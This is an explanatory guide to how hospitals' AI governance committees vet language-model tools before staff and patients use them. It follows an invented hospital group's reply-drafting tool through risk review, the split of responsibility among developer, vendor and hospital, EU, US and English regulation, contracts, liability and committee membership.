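# AI governance committees in hospitals and other organisations: how institutions decide which language models to release to their staff and patients

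## What an AI governance committee at a deploying institution does

An AI governance committee at a hospital, company or public agency reviews AI tools before staff or patients use them. Some committees can approve or veto a tool, while others only advise the executive who holds the budget. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox), which drew on a working group of six US health systems, defines the job as assessing individual tools so that a health system can use them safely, fairly, effectively and lawfully with its own patients. It separates this from AI strategy, in which senior executives decide which kinds of tool deserve money and staff time. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI in several sectors. Eight described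 a board of this kind, usually under a name specific to their organisation.

Many of the tools that now reach these committees run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to what it has written so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known public services built on such models.

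### From developer to patient

Larkmere Health, an invented hospital group used here as a running example, has three hospitals and about forty clinics. Its patients send several thousand questions a week through an online portal, and its doctors answer many of them in the evening. The director of primary care wants a tool that drafts a reply to each message using the patient's record. A clinician would check every draft, correct or discard it if necessary, and send the reply.

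The tool reaches Larkmere through a chain of organisations. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the underlying model. The vendor, which builds a product on that model, is in this case the firm that supplies Larkmere's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records. Its engineers write the model's standing instructions, choose which parts of the record go into it, and put a "draft reply" button in the doctor's inbox. Larkmere is the deploying institution, or deployer, because it puts the tool to use under its own authority. The users are its clinicians, and patients read what the clinicians send. *Making shiny objects illuminating* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) names a similar product, the reply-drafting feature of Epic, a large US EHR vendor, among the language-model tools already in use in health systems.

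Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so a hospital can run the model on its own computers. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes one hospital that did this. Although anyone could download the model, the project needed review by the board of directors, the data protection and information security officers, the compliance department and the works council, which represents employees. The security officer asked for a live audit, and staff had to take a course in AI literacy before they got access.

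This second release requires a different judgement from the first, because the developer decides whether a model is fit for the public at large without knowing Larkmere's records, referral rules or clinics' habits. Some faults lie entirely on the institution's side. Rush University System for Health in Chicago tried to give out clinic hours through an AI agent, a language model that takes actions in other software. Its chief information officer, Jeff Gautney, said in an American Medical Association (AMA) article that the hours were always two or three days out of date, because clinics emailed their changes to the marketing department, which then emailed the website provider. No test by the developer or the vendor would have found the cause of what looked like a model error.

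A hospital also cannot count on a regulator to have checked a tool. For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) interviewed 89 people in and around US health care. They point out that many algorithms used in care may fall outside the remit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that health systems must ensure new tools are safe whatever their FDA status. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* calls this a "flipped responsibility", because the health system, not the vendor or regulator, ends up accountable for validation. According to *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review, staff at UCI Health in California run a "second pass" even on algorithms that come built into the record system.

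Hospitals already approve doctors in much the same way. A specialty board certifies a surgeon, and each hospital then runs its own credentialing before the surgeon may operate there. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, draws this comparison and suggests that hospitals look to specialty societies for guidance on who should be trained in which AI tool, and how. Releasing the tools can also be a large undertaking. Parkview, a US health system, trained its staff department by department and cut back routine informatics support to free people for the launch of its AI tools. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, a Parkview physician likened the launch to a "mini EHR go-live".

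### Why text is harder to check than a score

Tools that draft replies are one of a handful of common language-model products in hospitals. Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a 2026 guide, reports that more than 600,000 US clinicians use them. Summarisation tools condense a long record or write the summary a patient takes home on discharge. HealthLeaders reported that Yale New Haven Health was assessing an Epic toolkit that does both. General chat assistants respond to whatever staff type. Agents, like the one at Rush, look things up or carry out tasks in other systems.

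Before language models, most hospital AI was predictive. These models output a risk score or a class, such as the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within thirty days. A committee can check such a model by waiting to see whether its predictions come true. If the model flags 200 patients as likely to return and 60 of them do, its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that were right, is 30 percent. The committee can compare this figure with the one for a rival model or for the nurses' own guesses.

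There is no such count for Larkmere's drafts. Suppose a patient asks whether to go on taking a blood pressure tablet. One good answer might be two sentences long and another six, and no later event shows which was correct. A courteous, well-spelled draft can be wrong because the cardiologist stopped the drug last week in a scanned letter that never reached the model. It can also leave out the one warning that mattered. Zhang and colleagues list three properties of language models that complicate governance: the same input can give different outputs, the models hallucinate (produce fluent statements with no basis in fact), and their answers may be incomplete. In Chief Healthcare Executive's *Why LLMs demand a rethink of healthcare AI governance* (2025), two founders of a digital health company compare a stroke detector that outputs yes or no with an assistant that writes clinical notes. They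 note that errors in the notes can pass for accurate information and go unnoticed for a long time. The founders have a commercial interest in the subject, but their observation holds for anyone who has to check plausible text.

Having a clinician read every draft, as Larkmere plans, helps less than it seems to. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without examining it, and note that language models state doubtful things in the same authoritative tone as certain ones. Checking thoroughly also means comparing each draft with the record, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

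General chat assistants raise a further difficulty because the user decides each time what the tool is for. Joyce and colleagues make the team that wants to deploy the tool responsible for defining its range of uses and testing safety and performance across that range.

### Drug committees and ethics boards

The closest precedent for a hospital's AI governance committee is the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, a panel of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators that manages the formulary, the list of medicines a hospital keeps available and the rules for using them. According to *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues, 2021), the main US hospital accreditor has required an active pharmacy and therapeutics committee since 1965. *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* finds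 that virtually every US hospital has a formulary and a committee to oversee it.

The procedure that Ciccarello and colleagues recommend for adding drugs would suit an AI committee with few changes. A clinician, never a company representative, applies to add a drug. Reviewers assess the published evidence, giving most weight to randomised trials, and treat any dossier from the manufacturer with "utmost caution". Voting members declare their conflicts of interest. The committee can add the drug, reject it, or add it with restrictions, and it keeps monitoring adverse events afterwards. At least one hospital programme had applied this model to software before chatbots arrived. *Development and Implementation of In-House Pharmacogenomic Testing Program* describes a panel, modelled on a pharmacy committee, that reviewed the advice a computer system gave doctors about patients' genes and medicines.

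An AI system can change in ways that a drug does not. A tablet's composition stays the same from year to year, so a trial done elsewhere remains informative. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports that workshop participants often likened AI to drugs, but cautions that AI systems can change through software updates, retraining, shifts in the data and adaptation to the place where people use them. Larkmere's vendor, for example, could replace the model behind the "draft reply" button overnight without changing the button.

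Kim and colleagues note that hospitals have quality management systems for laboratory tests and value analysis teams for devices, but had no established body for governing AI when they wrote. They cite antibiotics as a warning, because nearly 75 years passed between Alexander Fleming's recognition of antibiotic resistance and the first governance structures for it. In 2019 alone, resistance caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide. The parallel is loose, since a bad AI-drafted reply does not spread between patients as resistance does, but it shows the harm that can result when oversight begins after a technology is already widespread.

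The other forerunner is the research ethics board, which in the United States is called the institutional review board (IRB). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an IRB may approve a study only if it finds, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that subjects will give informed consent. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Officials of the institution cannot approve a study without the IRB's approval, though they may refuse one that it has approved. Many AI committees have no power as strong as this veto.

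An IRB reviews research, though, and Larkmere wants its tool for everyday work with no end date. None of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought an IRB was enough to govern AI. They noted that data projects are often exempt from IRB review and that IRBs were not designed for long-term monitoring. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* shows how a tool can pass between research review and oversight of everyday use. The hospital's ethics committee classed a language-model tool as a practice study, which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol, and the medical leadership then authorised its deployment. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a clearer division at UW Health in Wisconsin, where the IRB and research leadership oversee AI for research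 and the AI committee oversees AI for care. The two groups confer so that every application falls under one or the other.

### From risk scores to language models

Hospitals set up the first of these committees with predictive AI in mind. The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved its AI committee's charter on 22 July 2021, the committee's founders write in The Hospitalist. That was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Liao and colleagues say they could probably not have justified a committee at UW Health without several tools already in place that needed oversight.

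The committees' paperwork still reflects that origin. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* covers language processing and "human interactions", yet one of its stated aims is to identify at-risk patients better than current practice does. It also provides for new models to run in the background for six months before the committee decides whether to allow them into clinical work. This works for a readmission score, and it would work for Larkmere's drafting tool, which can write replies that nobody sees. It doesn't work for a chat assistant, which produces nothing to evaluate until someone types a question.

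Zhang and colleagues write that many health systems were still getting used to predictive models when ChatGPT appeared, and that the demand that followed pushed them to set up structures for ad hoc local decisions. Parker and colleagues found that some systems trained their existing software reviewers to ask the right questions about AI, some built a separate process, and some combined the two. Small institutions have followed. In *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, Batchelder and Dale describe the AI committee of a rural hospital in Newport, Vermont, where AI was arriving through clinical documentation, scheduling, billing and features built into the EHR.

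### The order of the work

Committees divide the work differently, but the steps come in roughly the same order. At Larkmere they would run as follows.

1. Intake. The director of primary care registers the request and states what the tool does, who will use it, which patient data it reads, and which vendor and model stand behind it. The director becomes the business owner, the named leader who answers for the tool's use. The tool goes into the inventory, Larkmere's list of its AI tools. At Michigan Medicine the co-chairs also ask at this point whether the need is real and whether the institution already has something similar.
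2. Sorting by risk. The committee assigns a risk tier, which sets how much review the tool gets. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, a little more than half of requests count as low risk and get a light review, as This Week Health reports. Tools that affect decisions facing patients, or that run with less human oversight, get a fuller one. Larkmere's tool writes to patients about their treatment, so it belongs in the second group.
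3. Testing. Larkmere tries the tool on its own past messages and records, which is local validation. It may add a silent run, in which the tool drafts replies to live messages while the drafts stay hidden from clinicians.
4. Decision. The committee approves the tool, limits it (to three clinics, say, or to messages that do not concern children), refuses it, or sends a recommendation to an executive who decides.
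5. Monitoring. A named person tracks errors, complaints and how much clinicians change the drafts, and the committee can pause the tool if the figures turn bad.

Joyce and colleagues propose splitting these tasks between two teams. A deployment team, which includes the business owner and someone who knows the technology, prepares the plans and the evidence. A governance team reviews them, and the two teams should share as few members as possible.

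Committees often review the same tool more than once. Parker and colleagues describe committees that recommend a pilot, study the results and then review the tool again before wider use. They also say that when a committee advises against a tool that executives badly want, the executives may send it back and ask the committee to find ways of reducing the risks. Larkmere's committee may also have to review an approved product again if the vendor changes the model, even though doctors see the same button in their inbox.

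## How responsibility is divided between developers, vendors and deploying institutions

Suppose that one of Larkmere's drafts tells a patient to keep taking a tablet her cardiologist stopped last week, and her doctor sends it unchanged. The developer trained a model that writes about drugs in the same confident tone whether or not its information is current. The vendor fed the model the medication list but left out scanned letters. Larkmere switched the tool on in clinics where changes reported by letter take days to reach that list, and the doctor did not open the record. Any of the four could have prevented the mistake. Statutes, contracts and courts divide the responsibility differently, and a governance committee needs to know its institution's share before it approves a tool.

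### What each party knows and controls

| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's general behaviour, safety tests before release, the retirement dates of old versions | Which records a hospital feeds the model, and who acts on the output |
| Vendor | Standing instructions, the parts of the record that reach the model, what appears on the user's screen, often the choice of model | How quickly a clinic updates its lists, and how carefully its doctors check drafts |
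| Deploying institution | Who gets the tool and for which uses, the quality of local records, staff training, time for checking, the decision to switch off | Training data, the model's internal workings, and often the vendor's instructions |

The division of responsibilities depends on the arrangement. A hospital that connects a general model to its own records does the vendor's job as well as its own, as does a developer that sells a finished medical product. The clinician who signs a note or sends a message controls only the last step, but how well that step works depends on all the earlier ones.

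The surgeons' white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, applies the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents to this situation. Each layer of defence has holes, and harm reaches the patient when the holes at the developer, the institution and the user line up. This explains why searching for a single responsible party so often fails. In Larkmere's case, better behaviour in any one layer would have been enough to prevent the harm.

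### Whether accountability should follow control

A natural rule is that each party answers for what it controls. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose accountability "in proportion to operational control". Under their framework, physicians are responsible for judgment in the individual case; institutions for local validation, fitting the tool into the workflow and monitoring its performance; and developers for the model's design, its updates and the handling of its known limitations. The framework is a normative proposal based on existing literature and presents no new data.

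The practical case for the rule is that it puts pressure on those who can change something. Larkmere could clear its backlog of letters within weeks, but it cannot retrain the model, so holding it responsible for the training would improve nothing. The rule also protects doctors. Pan and colleagues describe a health system whose tool, much like Larkmere's, drafts replies to portal messages. Some drafts are too reassuring, miss signs that a patient needs urgent attention, or conflict with the local triage protocol. A doctor may catch one such draft, but only the organisation can notice that the same fault recurs and act on it.

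The rule is hard to apply when an institution controls a tool but doesn't know why it fails. Larkmere has complete control over whether its staff use the tool, but it knows almost nothing about the causes of the tool's errors. Testing helps only partly. If Larkmere tried the tool on 500 old messages and found no dangerous drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At 3,000 messages a week, that is up to 18 dangerous drafts a week. A hospital that runs an open-weights model on its own computers can decide when the version changes, but it can't tell from the weights why a summary left out a drug.

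The argument that a hospital can refuse a product whose maker will not explain its limits has some force when the hospital buys the product separately, but much less when the product is a feature of a record system the hospital cannot realistically replace.

Control can also be divided so finely that the rule does not settle who is responsible. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 tax-paying hospitals and health systems, told the US health department that its members do not know who is accountable when vendors build a tool and hospitals configure, implement and monitor it. The federation wants developers to be accountable for flaws in their products, the government to avoid classing hospitals as developers, and clinicians to remain the final decision-makers. It accepts that responsibility is shared, but these requests together leave rather little of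 it to hospitals, an outcome in which the federation has an obvious interest.

Clinicians' control has the same weakness. A doctor with a full inbox may have formal authority to correct every draft but no time to do it. If Larkmere sets the pace of work, it controls much of what appears to be the doctor's decision.

The rule therefore works best when combined with a second rule that whoever has to answer for a tool must receive the information needed to do so. Current laws differ a good deal on this point.

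### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides most duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For a reply-drafting product, the vendor is normally the provider and the hospital the deployer. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties, which include informing firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits.

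The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can enter that class by two routes, one of which is through product safety law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions for this route, and both must hold. The AI system must be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product. EU device law requires such an assessment for all but the lowest-risk devices, so much of the AI that counts as a medical device is high-risk. A component whose failure would endanger health counts as a safety component even if the vendor describes it as a time-saver.

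The other route is a list of uses in an annex to the Act, and the main entry for hospitals is emergency triage. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft classes a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment. The draft does not class appointment tools or transcription of emergency calls as high-risk under this entry. If one module of a larger system has a listed use, the whole system becomes high-risk, so a hospital that added emergency triage to a portal assistant could make the entire assistant high-risk. Having a clinician review the output does not lower the classification. The draft is not binding, and the consultation on it ran until 23 July 2026.

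A hospital that deploys a high-risk system will have to meet the duties in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the Act's text on the Commission's help site. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it;
- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data;
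- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if use according to the instructions may present a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work, and, for the listed uses, tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

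The Act's conditions about control over data and logs put into law, almost word for word, the rule that accountability follows control. The Act also requires certain deployers, including public hospitals, to assess how listed high-risk uses affect fundamental rights.

#### When a hospital becomes the provider

A deployer, such as a hospital, can unintentionally take on the provider's much longer list of duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: the hospital puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market; it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk; or it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

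For language models, the change of purpose matters most because it takes so little work. A hospital that buys a general chat assistant to summarise documents, then instructs it, perhaps in a single paragraph, to rank emergency patients by urgency, has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't modified the model.

The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. It owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital could then have all the duties of a provider while knowing very little about the system. The exception is easy to defend because the hospital went ahead despite a clear warning, but a developer can put that warning in its standard terms for every customer.

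Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including any supplier of an AI model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is unclear from the text how this duty fits with the exception for a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that EU guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification were still being prepared.

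#### The postponed dates

Few of these duties bind a hospital yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities, including public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

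The duty to promote AI literacy already applies to every deployer, whatever the risk class, though the Omnibus softened it. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law on medical AI may also change again. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for such products.

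### Federal and state rules in the United States

American hospitals work under several partial rules, written by different bodies for different purposes.

The FDA regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describe the criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

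The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. The agency did not define "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and that the text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

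Larkmere's tool might meet these criteria if each draft showed the doctor which entries in the record it relied on. The case for excluding it would be weaker if drafts appeared without sources, at least when they gave advice about treatment. A chatbot that answers patients directly cannot use this exclusion, which covers support for professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device functions intended for patients or caregivers.

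Under the draft EU guidelines, a listed high-risk use remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews the output. The US criteria, by contrast, exclude some software from device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. This difference matters to a committee because the less the federal regulator checks, the more depends on whether the hospital's doctors actually carry out that review.

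Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, by contrast, binds hospitals directly. It forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule extends it to "patient care decision support tools". The American College of Radiology explains that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools they use that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule covers even paper flowcharts for triage, but only tools that bear on clinical decisions affecting patient care. It could well cover a tool that drafts treatment advice, but it would not cover Larkmere's scheduling software.

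The rule suits predictive AI better than language models. A committee can ask whether a readmission score uses age as a variable. A language model processes whole notes, in which age, sex and often ethnicity appear in passing, and no one can list the variables it uses.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply. On 22 October 2025, a federal court vacated parts of the 2024 rule in what HHS (2026), the federal health department, described as a ruling on gender identity. The department confirmed in its notice of 2 June 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force, which appears to include the duty on decision support tools. It is unclear how strictly the department will enforce that duty. In 2025, the College already described the department's intentions as unclear, after a reorganisation and the removal of several online compliance resources.

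Federal rules on EHR software come closest to giving hospitals the information they lack. Healthcare Dive reported that a rule finalised in 2023 requires developers of certified health software to let users see how to use a decision support tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. People in the field call this information the AI "model card". The rule covers only tools that come as part of certified software, so it doesn't require the developer of a chat assistant bought separately to provide this information.

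ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the office that certifies EHR software, would end that duty by removing the model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, and the existing duty stands until a final rule replaces it. If the requirements are removed, a hospital that wants the same information will have to get it through its contract.

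State laws add duties that differ from state to state. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, applies to hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. In California, Larkmere's plan would therefore depend on clinicians actually reviewing the messages. Texas has required health care providers since January 2026 to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The Federation of American Hospitals calls the state rules a "patchwork" and wants a single federal framework to override them.

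### England's paired safety standards

England has two information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 that match the division between vendor and hospital quite closely. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes refers to both.

The two standards set similar requirements for the manufacturer and the hospital. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with training in risk management. Each also keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how severe and likely it is, and what reduces the risk, and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the hospital, which uses it as a starting point for its own.

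In the stopped-tablet example, the manufacturer's log might list the hazard as "draft omits a recent change in medication" and the cause as the model reading only the structured medication list. As a control, the manufacturer might show the date of the last update on the screen. It then passes the remaining risk on to the hospital in writing. The hospital records the same hazard in its own log and adds local facts. It might note that letters in cardiology take four days to reach the list, and decide either to speed up the scanning or to keep the tool out of cardiology until it has.

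This arrangement deals with the knowledge problem better than dividing duties alone, because the party with inside knowledge has to write it down for the party that will use the tool. It is weaker when the manufacturer of the health product, usually the vendor, rents a general model, because the vendor may know little more about the model's training than the hospital does. A hospital that builds its own tool on such a model has to do the work required by both standards. NHS England has been reviewing the two standards, so a hospital should check the current versions before it relies on an old safety case.

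### What contracts move

The surgeons' white paper notes that companies supplying AI to hospitals may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to allocate risk. A disclaimer limits what the vendor promises, and may state that the output is not medical advice, that the vendor does not guarantee its accuracy, and that a clinician must verify everything. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from specified claims, so an indemnity against copyright suits does not cover a hospital sued by an injured patient. Some contracts make the hospital indemnify the vendor against claims from clinical use.

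A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Suppose Larkmere pays $300,000 a year for its drafting tool and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. A patient suffers a stroke after a faulty message, and Larkmere settles for $2 million. Even if the vendor accepts that it was entirely at fault, Larkmere recovers only $300,000, and Larkmere and its insurer bear the other $1.7 million. The cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract and can still sue the vendor directly.

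The vendor may have little room to offer better terms, because it is itself a customer of the developer and has accepted the developer's disclaimers and liability caps. The risk then tends to fall on the party with the least bargaining power. When that party is a small hospital, it seldom has the most control over the model.

Other contract terms limit how vendors use data. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences asks vendors to guarantee by contract that they will not use its inputs to retrain the general model, according to its chief clinical informatics officer in TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not restrict the disclosure of patient data once the identifying details have been removed, as the white paper points out, and others may be able to re-identify people by combining datasets. A ban on training with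 "protected health information" could therefore leave the vendor free to train on de-identified copies of the same notes, and a hospital that objects to this needs a ban that explicitly covers de-identified data too.

The contract terms most useful to a governance committee are often those that entitle the hospital to information. Notice of model changes gives the hospital time to repeat its tests before a new version goes live. To be useful, the notice clause should cover changes to both the model and the vendor's standing instructions, and it should let the hospital stay on the old version for a stated period. Audit rights let the hospital see the vendor's logs, test results and incident reports. A vendor with hundreds of customers will resist a separate audit by each one, so a shared report from an outside assessor may be the most that a single hospital can get.

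Article 25 of the EU AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The American hospitals' federation has asked the US government for voluntary model contracts for AI that falls outside device regulation. Model terms would help small hospitals most, since they have the fewest lawyers and the least bargaining power.

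### Who is liable when a message or note harms a patient

There is little case law on clinical AI, so any answer about liability rests largely on older legal principles. In the United States, the doctor who sent the message is the most exposed. The test for malpractice is whether a clinician gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and according to the white paper, courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. A doctor who forwards a draft about a stopped drug without looking at the record has a poor defence. Rejecting the AI's advice is not safe either. In a survey the paper cites, members of the public judged hypothetical cases, and clinicians who refused an AI's suggestion to depart from standard care were no safer from blame.

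The hospital can be liable in two ways. As an employer, it is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the patient may not need to prove anything about the committee. It can also be negligent in its own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital owes its patients safe and adequate equipment, and must adopt and enforce adequate rules for their care. The white paper applies similar duties to AI, so a hospital could be negligent if it used a tool that was unverified or not approved for the clinical context, skipped necessary updates, or kept running a system that performed badly.

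A claim against the vendor or developer would argue that the product was defective, or that the company failed to warn of a known limit. The patient would have a plausible failure-to-warn claim over the stopped tablet if the vendor knew that its tool did not read scanned letters and never told Larkmere. If the manual disclosed this limit, the claim would mostly be against the hospital. A design defect in a language model is harder to prove, because the patient's lawyers would need evidence about training that only the developer holds.

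The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will make it easier for injured people to bring claims against manufacturers of software, including AI, because it treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, will be able to presume that its product was defective. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

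An error in an AI-drafted note can harm a patient much later. For example, an ambient scribe might record that a patient tolerates penicillin when she said she does not, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague prescribes the drug eight months later. Because the colleague reasonably relied on a signed record, the likely defendants are the doctor who signed it and the hospital. The hospital's position would be worse if it had already seen the same kind of error in other notes.

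If no clinician reads a model's message before it goes out, the deployer no longer has a clinician who would be held responsible first for errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong advice about fares from its website chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision isn't binding on hospitals, and the sum was under a thousand dollars, but it is hard to see why a court would treat a hospital's unsupervised chatbot more leniently.

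### Whether committee review protects the institution

Review can protect a hospital because negligence law requires reasonable care, and a careful decision can meet that standard even if it turns out badly. If the hospital's duty is to vet and monitor tools, then minutes, test results and a record of conditions are evidence that it did so. They can show that the committee knew of a risk, judged it acceptable for stated reasons and took steps to reduce it.

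The patient's lawyer can use the same file. It may show that a pharmacist on the committee warned in March about stopped drugs, that the committee approved the tool in April on condition of monthly audits, and that nobody carried out an audit after June. A hospital's own rules can count against it in court. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost his leg after poor treatment of a fracture. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that the jury could consider the hospital's bylaws, along with licensing and accreditation standards, as evidence of what the hospital should have done.

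Legal privilege may keep some of a committee's records out of court. Most US states protect medical peer review records to some degree, and a 2005 federal law protects certain material that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations. Legislators wrote these protections for reviewing clinicians' work and analysing safety problems. Deciding whether to buy software looks more like ordinary management, so records of those decisions may get no protection. Adding a lawyer to the committee does not by itself make its minutes confidential. Because the scope of protection varies by state, a hospital should take legal advice before the committee first meets.

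On balance, the case for keeping a record is stronger, mainly because emails, help-desk tickets and the vendor's release notes exist as evidence even without a committee, and a hospital that never reviewed the tool would have to explain why. The white paper recommends committees and credentialing to lower clinical risk, but acknowledges that such governance measures may not settle who is liable when harm occurs.

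The main legal risk arises when a hospital doesn't follow the conditions its committee recorded. If Larkmere's committee approves the drafting tool on condition that a pharmacist checks fifty sent replies each month, the condition helps the hospital only while the pharmacist has time to do the checks. If the committee doubts that the pharmacist will have time, it would do better to set a condition the clinics can meet or withhold approval until the post is funded.

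## Choosing the members and setting the committee's authority

A committee's membership largely determines which problems it notices. Larkmere's committee, for example, can tell whether a pharmacist has time to check fifty replies a month only if one of its members runs the pharmacy or works in the clinics. What the committee can do about a problem then depends on its formal powers. Hospitals differ widely in both the members they choose and the powers they grant.

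### The seats

The health systems that Parker and colleagues spoke to drew committee members from clinical care, IT, informatics, law, privacy, compliance, ethics, finance, human resources and patient engagement. Some of these people already knew AI, while others needed training in what it meant for their own field.

Practising clinicians know how the work gets done, while a chief medical officer who last ran a clinic eight years ago might not. A family doctor on Larkmere's committee would know that colleagues answer portal messages at ten at night, and would doubt that they check every draft against the record.

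Nurses need their own seat on the committee because a tool can change their work in ways that doctors never see. In many clinics, a nurse reads portal messages first to pick out the urgent ones. The nurse may pass over a message about chest pain if a reassuring draft reply is already attached. UCI Health's chief nursing executive sits on its committee, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but an executive does not work bedside shifts. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association, wants bedside nurses to help decide. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he discussed the work a new tool can add to a nurse's shift.

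Data scientists can judge whether the vendor's test messages resembled Larkmere's, and how many drafts someone must read before a low error count is good evidence that errors are rare. Experience with risk scores doesn't fully prepare them for this, because evaluating text requires clinicians to read the drafts and a written marking scheme, as well as statistics.

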